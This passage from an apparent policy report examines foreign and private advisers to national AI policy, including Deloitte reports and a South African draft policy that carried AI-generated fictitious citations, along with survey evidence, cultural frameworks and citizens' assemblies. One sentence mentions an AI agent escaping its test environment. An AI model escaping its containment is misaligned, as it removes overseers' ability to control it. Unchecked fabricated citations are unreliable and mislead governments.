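A shared idea can still be a good one, and Rwanda and Ghana both needed somebody to coordinate policy. It is harder to tell whether their leaders wanted the strategies they got. Iluobe and Selvan found safety more prominent in both countries' strategies than in their politicians' speeches, which might mean that the foreign advisers cared more about safety than the politicians did. This is weak evidence, because governments revise their strategies, politicians leave details out of speeches, and the gap between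 strategy and speeches was bigger in Ethiopia.

The similarities extend beyond these two countries, as every strategy in that study stressed development. Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub and Ethiopia wants to be its centre of excellence, goals that can't both be fully met. Shared advisers may explain some of this uniformity, but the countries are also all short of money and jobs. Foreign help did not keep awkward subjects out of the strategies. Kenya, another FAIR Forward partner country, lists "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms in its strategy among the problems it has to deal with.

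Copying from the EU is easier to trace because its AI Act has distinctive categories. The four risk classes in Kenya's bill are an obvious case. The African Union borrowed more selectively for its strategy. Okolo and Raji cite research that found some of the Act's phrasing in the strategy, but the drafters devised their own classification, which groups risks by the kind of harm. One group includes bias and weak data protection, and another includes unemployment and unequal access to AI.

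Even critics of imported standards find it hard to avoid using them. Okolo and Raji worry that European rules don't fit countries with different economies and weaker enforcement. Yet they fault a Nigerian bill for failing to sort risks into levels as the EU does, and for leaving out the OECD's principle on inclusive growth. They may be right about the bill, but a Nigerian drafter reading their criticism would reasonably conclude that the quickest way to satisfy the experts is to copy the EU and the OECD.

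### Deloitte's report for Australia

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The report was not about AI policy, but it is relevant here because of how errors got into it and who found them.

On 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date of Deloitte's final report, a journalist emailed DEWR a list of errors found by a welfare academic. DEWR later released the list among internal emails under freedom of information law. Deloitte had cited, on six pages, two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist. It had also cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. It used the article to support a point about software design, but Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025) reports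 that the document also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte also used it to fill in citations and summarise a court case, and did not tell the department. When the errors came to light, Deloitte's staff apologised for badly transcribed references but did not mention AI. The department seems to have learned the cause from a letter Deloitte sent to a different ministry.

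Tania Rishniw, a senior official, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis. She asked the firm to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587, and it did. The refund was about 22 per cent of the original contract value, which CFO Dive puts at about A$440,000. In October Deloitte's chief executive apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and accepted that staff had not followed the firm's review and oversight procedures.

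Most of the blame belongs to Deloitte, which caused these errors and hid how they had happened. But the department accepted the report without looking up the references. The department has been gentler in public than Rishniw was in private. Its web page for the corrected report refers to "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" (DEWR, 2025).

Deloitte says the corrections don't affect its findings. This could be true, since much of the review compared the system with the rules it was meant to follow. But if the conclusions stay the same when the evidence cited for them turns out not to exist, readers can't tell what the conclusions were based on.

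### Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The government published the 526-page plan in May 2025, and CTV News reported that it was meant to guide ten years of hiring. Six months later, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to research that did not seem to exist.

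Deloitte used one of the false citations to argue that paying nurses to stay is cheaper than recruiting new ones, and another to argue that hiring locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Martha MacLeod, named as a co-author of the first study, told The Independent that her team had never done such an analysis and never had the financial data for it. Both claims are plausible, which probably helped them escape scrutiny, and a health ministry might easily base its budget on them.

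Deloitte Canada accepted full responsibility for the accuracy of its work and stood by its recommendations. A spokesperson said that staff had used AI "selectively" to support a few citations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm did not answer the newspaper's question about a refund. The health department also defended the plan, saying that its main value was a model for forecasting staff numbers and that the false citations did not affect the model.

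A local resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator. In May 2026 it told him that it had no power to investigate, because the government had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and the regulator supervises only Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm. A government that hires a well-known accounting firm may assume that accountants' professional rules apply to the work, but they did not apply to this contract.

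Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, also revealed that Deloitte helped with the government's reply to his first questions. Ricochet, which published the story with The Independent, describes an internal email that lists Deloitte among those who approved a draft. Another email, sent less than an hour later, said the firm had "requested a small edit". The health minister was not comfortable with the result and wrote her own statement. Her department says it consulted Deloitte only to get the timetable of the firm's review right. Even so, officials let a contractor comment on how they described its failure.

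Deloitte made the errors, but the province had no system for catching them. Two months earlier, false citations had turned up in the Education Accord, a long-term plan for the province's schools. Local professors had led that project, so local knowledge did not prevent the errors. The premier's office said then that reviewing its rules on AI was not a priority, and it ordered a review only after the Deloitte case.

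In the Newfoundland plan, Deloitte recommended that the province use generative AI to support clinical decisions and analyse hospital data. The firm helps clients install such systems and plans to invest $3 billion in generative AI by 2030, according to Paoli. The recommendation may be sound, but a careful ministry would still get a second opinion from someone who doesn't make money from installing these systems.

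### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026. On 24 April, the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Malatsi, about problems with the draft. The next day, the news site News24 reported that some of the draft's references were fictitious. Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April. According to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news service SAnews, he said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

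The draft had 67 references over 86 pages, and at least six were false. iAfrica reports that Malatsi later told parliament his department had learned about the false references from the press. Two officials, whom the department has suspended, admitted using ChatGPT to edit the text without telling their superiors.

A foreign document may also have played a part. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that officials had used a Chilean document as background and translated it from Spanish. She called it the source of the references. When the committee's chair asked whether false references had come from Chile into South African policy, she would not confirm it because the investigation was continuing. If they had, it would be an extreme example of the risk of copying a text without checking it.

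Either way, the state was mainly at fault. No consultancy wrote the draft, and Chile had not asked anyone to rely on its document. The text went through drafting, internal review and the cabinet, apparently without anyone looking up the references. The minister's explanation became the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. According to iAfrica, News24 had also recently found more than 100 invented references in a white paper on immigration from another department, Home Affairs.

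Malatsi then turned to outsiders to repair the damage, and did so more carefully than most. He appointed a review panel of seven people from South African universities, research and law, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, who runs an AI institute at the University of the Witwatersrand. The members work unpaid and had to declare conflicts of interest. They can challenge the evidence and recommend changes, but the department does the writing, partly so that its staff learn from it.

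The department first hoped to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. The draft is now due before the cabinet by March, and the public can comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). South Africa has lost about a year because nobody checked the 67 references, which would have taken about seventeen hours at fifteen minutes each.

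In all three cases, someone outside government found the errors. False citations are also the easiest kind of bad advice to detect, because anyone can check whether a source exists. A government may correct all of them and still have let an adviser decide which risks to leave out.

### AI companies as advisers

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as an extension of the Stargate data-centre project. It offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and services, and set up funds for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate network. OpenAI said it aimed to spread "democratic AI", though the first partner, the United Arab Emirates, is not a democracy.

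The company knows more about its models than any consultant does, and it can train thousands of teachers or civil servants quickly. But it has little reason to tell a government that a small open model would be enough, as the UN's scientific panel has done. Free training also creates habits, so education ministry staff who learn AI by using ChatGPT will probably write their next contract with ChatGPT in mind.

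Some agreements combine buying with oversight. In July 2025 Britain signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI that covers investment, the use of AI in public services, and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. The government is therefore seeking investment from a company that its own institute has to test. The institute's frank incident report suggests that it has stayed independent of the company so far.

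AI companies also hire people who know how governments work. OpenAI chose George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to lead its programme for countries. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first AI summit and set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. A minister negotiating with an AI company may therefore be talking to a former colleague, though neither appointment is evidence of impropriety.

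A government can still criticise a company it has partnered with. OpenAI announced an Australian programme in December 2025, with plans for a large data centre in Sydney. Nine months later, Prime Minister Albanese criticised the company over the Medicare breach. But Australia is rich and has other suppliers. A government that relied on OpenAI for its schools and had no alternative might have criticised it less openly.

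### Safety researchers and their funders

People who warn about severe AI risks also want attention and action from governments, even if few of them would profit. They increasingly have money to spend on getting both. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call from the philanthropic Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic Ventures, invited proposals for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe. The two funders expect to give away about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and the funders planned to decide within eight weeks, so it is too early to judge the results.

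The money is for researchers, writers, "builders" and people who organise meetings. The call groups the work under five aims:

- getting middle powers to recognise what is at stake
- building their leverage
- using that leverage to make AI safer
- helping the great powers to coordinate
- bringing more people into the field

These aims rest on the funders' belief that AI able to automate AI research will likely exist within a decade, perhaps much sooner. They also think the consequences could include extreme concentrations of power or even human extinction. For the timing, the funders cite five analyses, from sources such as Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Nearly all come from people who already work on the dangers of advanced AI. This is close to what Haas called an epistemic community, a group with shared beliefs about causes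 and about what counts as good evidence.

The people in it may well be right, and events in 2026 have made their worries look more reasonable than they did two years ago. But someone who thinks that automated AI research is decades away, or that Kenya should concentrate on cheap access to existing models, has no obvious heading to apply under. The call also gives ten examples of middle powers: the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. All ten are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The funders say that the list isn't fixed and that they would consider good proposals from elsewhere. Even so, the money will probably fund many more papers about Japan's interests than about Nigeria's.

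The fund's six advisers include Anton Leicht, who puts national interests first, and Yoshua Bengio, who stresses loss of control, so the fund hears more than one view. But a foreign minister who consulted both might want to know that they advise the same funder.

Philanthropy can leave a state as dependent as consultancy does. Each of the largest grants, at $2 million, would pay for the ten-person national team outlined earlier for more than a year. Most of this money will presumably go to people in think tanks and universities, where the knowledge stays when government staff move on. Some of these people may later take jobs in government, as others have in Britain, and the state would benefit from that.

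Safety funders can have financial interests too. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the biggest donors to AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Strict rules might lower the value of such a stake, or raise it if smaller rivals couldn't meet them. A ministry should ask a safety institute who funds it and what else those funders own, just as it would ask Deloitte whether the firm sells the software it recommends.

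Foreign influence can be subtle even when it is disclosed. Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments mostly neglect structural risks, a category they took largely from the safety literature. They also thank people at a 2026 conference of the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk, for inspiring some of their thinking. Their finding still holds, but they measured African strategies against a list of risks written mostly by non-Africans, and an African researcher starting from scratch might have included others.

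The Astralis call is more open than many consultancy contracts. Anyone can read how much funding is available, who drafted the text, who advised on it and what the funders believe. By contrast, the price of Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland became public only after someone filed an access-to-information request.

### What outsiders can offer

Some knowledge, such as how to test a frontier model, is so scarce that a government has to import it. If Peru refused advice from foreign testers, it would have to rely on the developers' accounts of their models, and the developers are foreign too.

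Foreign advisers can help a government write an AI strategy faster. An adviser who has helped to write three knows which clauses caused trouble, and can save the fourth government a year of finding out. South Africa's officials worked mostly without outside help, and their policy will be well over a year late.

Foreign advisers can also be less beholden to local interests. A frank report on how many jobs AI may replace would hurt Kenya's outsourcing companies, and a Kenyan professor who depends on their donations might hesitate to write it, while a German adviser would not. A foreign engineer may also find it easier to say that the president's favourite data-centre project has no reliable electricity supply. Advisers are most independent when their own funder has nothing at stake, so GIZ is probably a better judge of a Kenyan telecoms company than of a German one.

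The Canadian and South African cases don't support preferring local advice to foreign advice either. Whether the government checks the work matters more than where the adviser lives, because local professors and civil servants also endorsed research that did not exist.

### Rules for using outside advice

A government should publish every contract for advice on AI, including the price, and name whoever pays when the advice is free. The contract should say which legal entity is doing the work and which regulator, if any, supervises it. Chris Bruce found this out only a year later. The contract should also require the adviser to disclose any use of AI. Australia's department had agreed to one use and Deloitte still added others, so disclosure works only if the government checks. A ministry that holds back a fifth of the fee until its staff have verified the references can refuse to pay that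 part if they find problems. Australia had already paid and had to ask for money back.

On contested questions, ministers should hear experts who disagree in the same meeting, because in separate meetings each could leave out the other's best objection. A Canadian minister deciding whether to join a coalition against superintelligence could invite Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Anton Leicht together, and ask each what evidence would change his mind. Citizens' assemblies should also hear opposing witnesses together.

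Local co-authors help if they have real power over the text. A Ghanaian researcher whom a foreign firm hires to arrange interviews has little influence over the firm's conclusions, but one who drafts half the chapters and has the right to publish a dissent can influence them. That co-author will also still be in Accra when the ministry has questions two years later. Local co-authors' work needs checking too, as the Education Accord showed.

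The government also needs a few people of its own who can reject the work. They need to be able to look up sources, rerun a calculation, and recognise when a strategy would suit any country on the continent, but they don't have to be better than the consultants at everything. Their minister also has to be willing to back them, which is often harder, because rejecting a report means admitting that the ministry paid for a bad one. Medicine Hat News (2025) quotes a Canadian professor of public administration as saying that a civil servant who relied on false evidence would face at least a reprimand; consultants should face a similar risk.

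Finally, the government should keep a public record of what each adviser proposed and what officials changed. Readers could then see whether ministers had accepted a foreign draft unchanged, and later officials would know why a clause was there. This would take almost no extra work, since the record usually exists. For example, when Deloitte corrected its Australian report, it sent the department a copy with every revision marked, in an email headed "Not for distribution".

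## How culture and institutions shape national judgement

An adviser can have all the facts about an AI model right and still misjudge how a country will weigh them. Some people think this hardly matters because AI risk is the same everywhere. They argue that an agent that can break into a server in Oslo can break into one in Nairobi, so culture affects only how a government should explain the danger. Others reply that societies differ in what they count as harm, whom they trust to decide, and how much risk they will tolerate.

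Segun and colleagues write that the risks of frontier models are universal but will not affect everyone equally, and that a long history of foreign powers undermining African sovereignty gives Africans good reason to want control over their technology. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024), a review of 150 studies, puts more weight on culture. It contrasts Western worries about privacy and individual rights with African worries about dependence on foreign companies. But Frimpong could read only English sources, and expert writing about a region is weak evidence of what people there think.

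A country can reasonably apply its own tolerance for risk when its people are the ones who bear it. Kenya, for example, can set its own standard for a diagnostic tool used on Kenyan patients. But a developer that might lose control of a model puts both Kenyans and Norwegians at risk, so national differences in tolerance don't settle how careful it should be.

### What the newest surveys found

Gallup asked adults in 37 countries how they felt about AI, and in 34 of them more people had positive than negative feelings (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Worry is high in Western countries, according to Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026).

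Pew Research Center published gloomier results in the same month, also from 37 countries. More people expect AI to cause job losses than growth, and many are pessimistic about inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Both surveys can be right, since a call-centre worker in Manila may enjoy using a chatbot and still expect it to take her job.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) found that 52 per cent of people across 30 countries were excited about products that use AI and 53 per cent said AI made them nervous, so some must have said both. When Pew Research Center let people in 25 countries say they were equally excited and concerned, no more than three in ten in any country said they were mainly excited.

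Trust in governments varies more widely. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 81 per cent of people in Singapore trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76 per cent in Indonesia and 31 per cent in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent. Pew also asked about foreign powers, in a survey of more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026. In several countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Pakistan, people trust China more than its Western rivals to regulate AI, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). If a Malaysian minister adopted American safety rules, voters might not find them more credible than Chinese ones.

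The best evidence on regulation comes from an experiment reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other two features.

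The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Countries differed more over who should be in charge. The British favoured government, Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People in all four countries preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. So people in these countries broadly agree on the aim of regulation, which supports the universal view, but not on who should have authority.

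### What the surveys cannot show

Many survey respondents know little about AI. In Pew's 25-country survey, about half of Japanese adults said they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans. A Kenyan who calls AI good for humanity may be thinking of a phone app, and has probably never heard of an AI agent escaping its test environment.

The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, lets people say that they have not heard of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed responses from 40,960 people in 24 countries in its latest wave. About one in six gave no view on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 57 per cent of the rest said it was good. No respondents in Morocco or Singapore were recorded as saying they had not heard of AI, which may be due to the questionnaire or its translation. In one country,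 the estimated share of people with a view changes by 32 percentage points depending on how researchers treat "don't know" answers.

Translation can change the meaning of a survey question, since a word for "trust" may suggest reliability in one language and loyalty in another. People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Psychologists have long found that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do, which can make two equally worried publics look different.

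Online surveys may also overstate enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries through online panels and found that people in emerging economies were more favourable to AI than people elsewhere. Egyptians who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than the average Egyptian, while in Finland the difference would be small.

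### Values, growth or trust in the state

Cultural values are a poor guide to what any one person thinks of AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. Favourable views ranged from 49 per cent among one group of religious traditionalists to 62 per cent among secular individualists, though two other religious groups reached about 61 per cent. The 13-point gap is large enough to decide most elections, but group membership accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation between individuals.

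The best predictor was a belief that science and technology make the world better. It ranked among the leading predictors in all 24 countries, though it seems similar to the opinion it predicts. Other patterns did not generalise well across countries. A statistical model trained on 23 countries and tested on the remaining one did little better than chance when that country was Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia or Morocco.

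Japan shows how easily a cultural explanation can go wrong. Frimpong attributes a positive Japanese view of AI to a culture of harmony and familiarity with robots. But the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* starts from survey data showing a negative view, and suggests that a bleak economic outlook, low trust in the authorities and low use of AI may explain it.

Growth prospects fit more of the evidence. Ipsos also finds that excitement about AI seems to go with a country's economic outlook. People who expect their country to get richer may see AI as part of that, while people in a stagnant economy may expect to lose a job and not find another. Current wealth fits the evidence less well, since Stanford HAI finds optimism throughout Southeast Asia, even though Singapore is much richer than Indonesia.

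The evidence on trust in the state is mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Thai study which found that trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government itself. But in the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people who trusted their government were no more likely to support regulating AI. These findings are compatible, since someone who trusts the state may be happy to use its chatbot, while someone who distrusts it may want strict rules but doubt that officials would apply them fairly.

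No study compares all three explanations well. The closest is *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), which uses the 47-country data from Gillespie and colleagues. People in more democratic countries accept AI less, even after controlling for income, education, age and knowledge of AI. The link is small, with five more points on a ten-point democracy index associated with acceptance 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale. Controlling for democracy also shrinks the extra enthusiasm in emerging economies by 35 to 40 per cent. A measure of individualism made little difference, but it was missing for some countries.

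Kiss and Rosa-García warn that these are correlations, and that 47 countries are too few to test many causes at once. They also measured present income rather than expected growth, and democracy rather than trust in the state. People in an authoritarian country may trust their rulers, or may think it safer to tell a pollster that they do. Rice and Wu's *Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did test institutional trust, alongside awareness and economic factors, in 20 economies. Flanders and Nungsari report that most of the effects it found on individuals were small.

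On this evidence, a government shouldn't claim that its culture requires a particular AI policy. Public opinion doesn't determine policy either. Japan's public is fairly pessimistic about AI, but its leaders want to make the country the most "AI-friendly" in the world. Whether a government acts on a warning depends partly on who can bring it to a minister and who can stop the minister from acting.

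### How a warning reaches a decision in four countries

Japanese governments prefer to settle disagreements before a vote. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, the government set up an AI Strategy Council of academics, lawyers and executives under Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. A study group attached to the council later considered whether Japan needed a law, took public comments, and reported in February 2025. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Regulators can act without waiting for a council, as Japan's privacy commission did in June 2023 when it warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive data.

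In Japan, any ministry with a stake in a proposal can slow it down, and so can the Liberal Democratic Party, which reviews the government's bills before the cabinet approves them. The party's General Council decides unanimously by custom, so a few determined members can hold up a bill. Companies also get an early hearing, which probably helps to explain why the Act has no penalties. The system exposes practical problems early, but outsiders seldom learn which warnings were dropped. The party's review of bills dates only from 1962, which suggests that the system is not simply a product of Japanese culture. Japan also likes to build on existing agreements in its diplomacy. At the UN in September, according to Jahangir and Hendrix, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles and a code of conduct that Japan had launched with other governments.

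Singapore's ministers can legislate quickly. They introduced a bill against deepfakes of election candidates on 9 September 2024, and parliament passed it on 15 October. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025, so a bill the cabinet wants will pass. For most AI risks, though, ministers prefer testing and guidance to new laws. The technology regulator, IMDA, develops tests with companies, publishes voluntary frameworks and revises them as the technology changes.

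In Singapore, IMDA, the central bank or the AI safety institute can raise an alarm, and opposition members can ask about it in parliament, but in practice only the cabinet can block action. This works well when ministers listen to good engineers. It offers less protection when ministers are wrong, partly because a 2019 law lets them order people to publish corrections to statements the ministers consider false. A researcher who thought the official tests too lenient might hesitate to say so. The 81 per cent who trust the government on AI may be responding to a good record, but they also hear less criticism of their government than people in many democracies hear of theirs.

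Kenya's 2010 constitution requires Parliament to involve the public in making laws, and lets anyone petition Parliament or go to court in the public interest. Kenyans used several of these routes against Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are human. In 2023 thousands queued in Nairobi to be scanned in return for cryptocurrency. The government suspended the project that August, and a parliamentary committee investigated. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, went to the High Court, which ruled in May 2025 that collecting the data was unlawful and ordered it deleted.

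In Kenya, a small organisation can raise an alarm and a judge can block a company or a ministry. A court can also strike down a law because Parliament consulted the public badly. The Court of Appeal did this to the Finance Act 2023, though the Supreme Court reversed the decision three months later. The threat gives officials a reason to consult, but they often do so only once a bill is complete, and in technical English. Because few Kenyans have heard much about AI, a hearing on frontier models will mostly attract companies, lawyers and campaigners.

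The United Arab Emirates has no political parties. Its Federal National Council can discuss bills and recommend changes, but the rulers can ignore those recommendations. In January 2024 President Mohamed bin Zayed created a council to direct AI policy and investment in Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate. His brother Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser, chairs both that council and G42, the country's leading AI company. A warning to the council about G42's systems could therefore go to the company's own chair.

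An Emirati official, the central bank or a trusted foreign partner can raise an alarm privately. A journalist or academic who raised one publicly would risk prosecution, because spreading "rumours" is a crime. Within the country, only the ruling families can block action, but the United States can also block it because the UAE needs American chips. When American officials worried about G42's links with China, the company removed Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. The rulers could sign the Call for Control, or later withdraw from it, without asking a parliament.

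### What Ubuntu would change

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other people". In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi argues that AI is designed around a Western view of the person as a separate, calculating individual, which leaves out harm to the relationships people depend on. A regulator who took this seriously would consider how a system affects families and communities as well as its user.

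Suppose a Kenyan company wants to use AI to decide who gets small loans through a phone app. An ordinary review would check whether the borrower consented and whether the model treats groups fairly. An Ubuntu review would also consider the borrower's friends, because the app may copy their numbers from her phone and the lender may call them if she falls behind. It might require a person to hear her explanation before the company stops lending to her, and favour a new repayment plan over a permanent mark on her credit record. It could also count a good record in a savings group as evidence that she repays her debts.

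Data protection law already covers some of this without relying on Ubuntu. In 2023 Kenya's data commissioner fined a lender for misusing contacts from borrowers' phones, under a law that draws heavily on Europe's. The hearing and the repayment plan go further than that law requires. But Ubuntu could also support the opposite decision, because a lender might argue that a debtor's friends have a right to know about the debt and to press her to repay, so somebody still has to decide which reading of Ubuntu applies.

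### What Māori data governance would change

Māori data governance has clearer rules about who decides. Its supporters in New Zealand argue that information about Māori people, language and land belongs partly to the group, so one person's consent is not always enough. They base this on Māori authority over treasured possessions, which the Māori text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi guarantees. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, put the idea into practice in 2018, when about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster built its own speech recognition tools and refused to sell the recordings to an American company.

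Suppose New Zealand's health service wants to give a foreign developer recordings of Māori patients to train a medical chatbot. Under ordinary privacy rules, the service would get each patient's consent or remove the names. Under Māori data governance, a body chosen by the relevant tribes would also have to agree. It could refuse, forbid other uses of the recordings, require the developer to store them in New Zealand, or claim a share of the benefits for Māori health.

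A refusal could leave Māori speakers with a worse chatbot or none. It also may not keep the language out of foreign models, since OpenAI had already trained its speech model Whisper on Māori audio. Still, the approach gives a specific body a veto over a specific contract, which makes it easier to apply than a general appeal to community. Other countries could adopt a similar veto for languages with few speakers.

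### Who speaks for a culture

A label such as Ubuntu can hide disagreement among the people it is supposed to describe. South Africa's Constitutional Court appealed to Ubuntu when it abolished the death penalty in 1995, although the court's president was prepared to assume that most South Africans wanted to keep the penalty for the worst murders. The judges were choosing among South African values rather than reporting what everyone believed. In *The End of Ubuntu* (2013), the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi call the revival of Ubuntu an elite project and argue that the ethic suits small, close communities better than modern states. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz replied that the ethic can be reworked for modern life.

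Māori disagree among themselves too. Many live in cities, far from their tribe's land, and may not feel that tribal leaders speak for them. Māori politicians belong to parties that hold opposing views of what the Treaty requires. A health official who consulted only one friendly organisation could claim Māori approval that many Māori would dispute.

Officials can also use culture to avoid scrutiny. In the 1990s Singapore's founding prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, argued that Western-style democracy did not suit East Asian societies. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied in *Is Culture Destiny?* (1994) that Asia had democratic traditions of its own and that its authoritarian leaders were the main obstacle to democracy. A minister responsible for AI could similarly argue today that privacy or public consultation does not suit the country's culture.

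National control over technology can leave citizens exposed to surveillance by their own government. Segun and colleagues want African control over technology, but they also report that activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear governments will use facial recognition against opponents. Ugandan police say their cameras have helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Keeping the camera data in Uganda does little to protect protesters if the police can search it at will.

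A minister who says a policy reflects national values should be able to name a decision those values would change and say who in the country objects. For example, if a Ghanaian ministry rejects a foreign safety test as culturally unsuitable, it should publish the questions it would ask instead, along with the views of Ghanaians who wanted to keep the test.

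## How a national deliberation could be run

A national deliberation is an organised process in which a country's public and institutions weigh evidence and reach a reasoned position that government must respond to. It can give ministers a good guess at what people would think about AI if they had time to learn about it, which an opinion poll can't do. Most deliberations include a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers call the lottery sortition, and they usually adjust it so that the group resembles the population.

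Governments have used such groups for decades, on subjects from abortion to urban planning. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites an OECD database that held 733 examples by October 2023. National examples on AI are still rare. The most useful evidence comes from Switzerland, Taiwan and Canada, which tried very different methods, and from two older deliberations about nuclear power.

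### Forty people in Lausanne

In November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of the 734 people who filled in a questionnaire, 177 were willing and free to attend all four days. The organisers then selected participants by a lottery weighted towards groups with few volunteers. Graduates made up 49 per cent of the volunteers but 38 per cent of the final group.

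Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what it needs in data, computing power and energy. Two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. The participants identified eight groups of issues, cut them to five, and spent the last day writing proposals on a large screen where everyone could see the edits.

The participants agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans and a task force on cybercrime. Loss of control was not one of their five issues, although 63 per cent of questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were worried about jobs. The preamble does include a call for limits on AI's power to decide things by itself. Perhaps the participants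 thought Switzerland could do little about frontier AI, but the report also lists no speaker on the subject.

The participants gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. In one of the proposals they wrote themselves, they called for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. This may be a good idea, but an institution that could gain from the recommendations shouldn't also give the opening lecture.

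The EPFL AI Center and a foundation paid for the assembly, which no government had commissioned. The final report offers the proposals as a basis for future debate and records no official promise to respond to them.

### Taiwan's online deliberations

Taiwan's government ran its own deliberations, largely online. In 2023 Audrey Tang, then digital minister, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, on "Alignment Assemblies". TIME's *Audrey Tang* describes these as online forums where people could comment on the uses, ethics and regulation of AI. Their effect on policy is hard to trace.

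A deliberation in March 2024 had a clearer result. It concerned advertisements shown to Taiwanese people in which faked videos of celebrities promoted fraudulent investments. The ministry texted 200,000 phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They read briefing material, questioned experts and talked in video rooms of about ten, where software managed speaking time. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement.

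In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to do this, and can make them liable for victims' losses if they leave up an advertisement they know is fraudulent. Officials were already working to curb scams, so the deliberation may have strengthened the law rather than caused it. Fraud also suited deliberation because hardly anyone defends it, and because a platform that sells advertising in Taiwan has to deal with Taiwanese regulators, unlike a developer training a model in California.

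### Canada's sprint and its council

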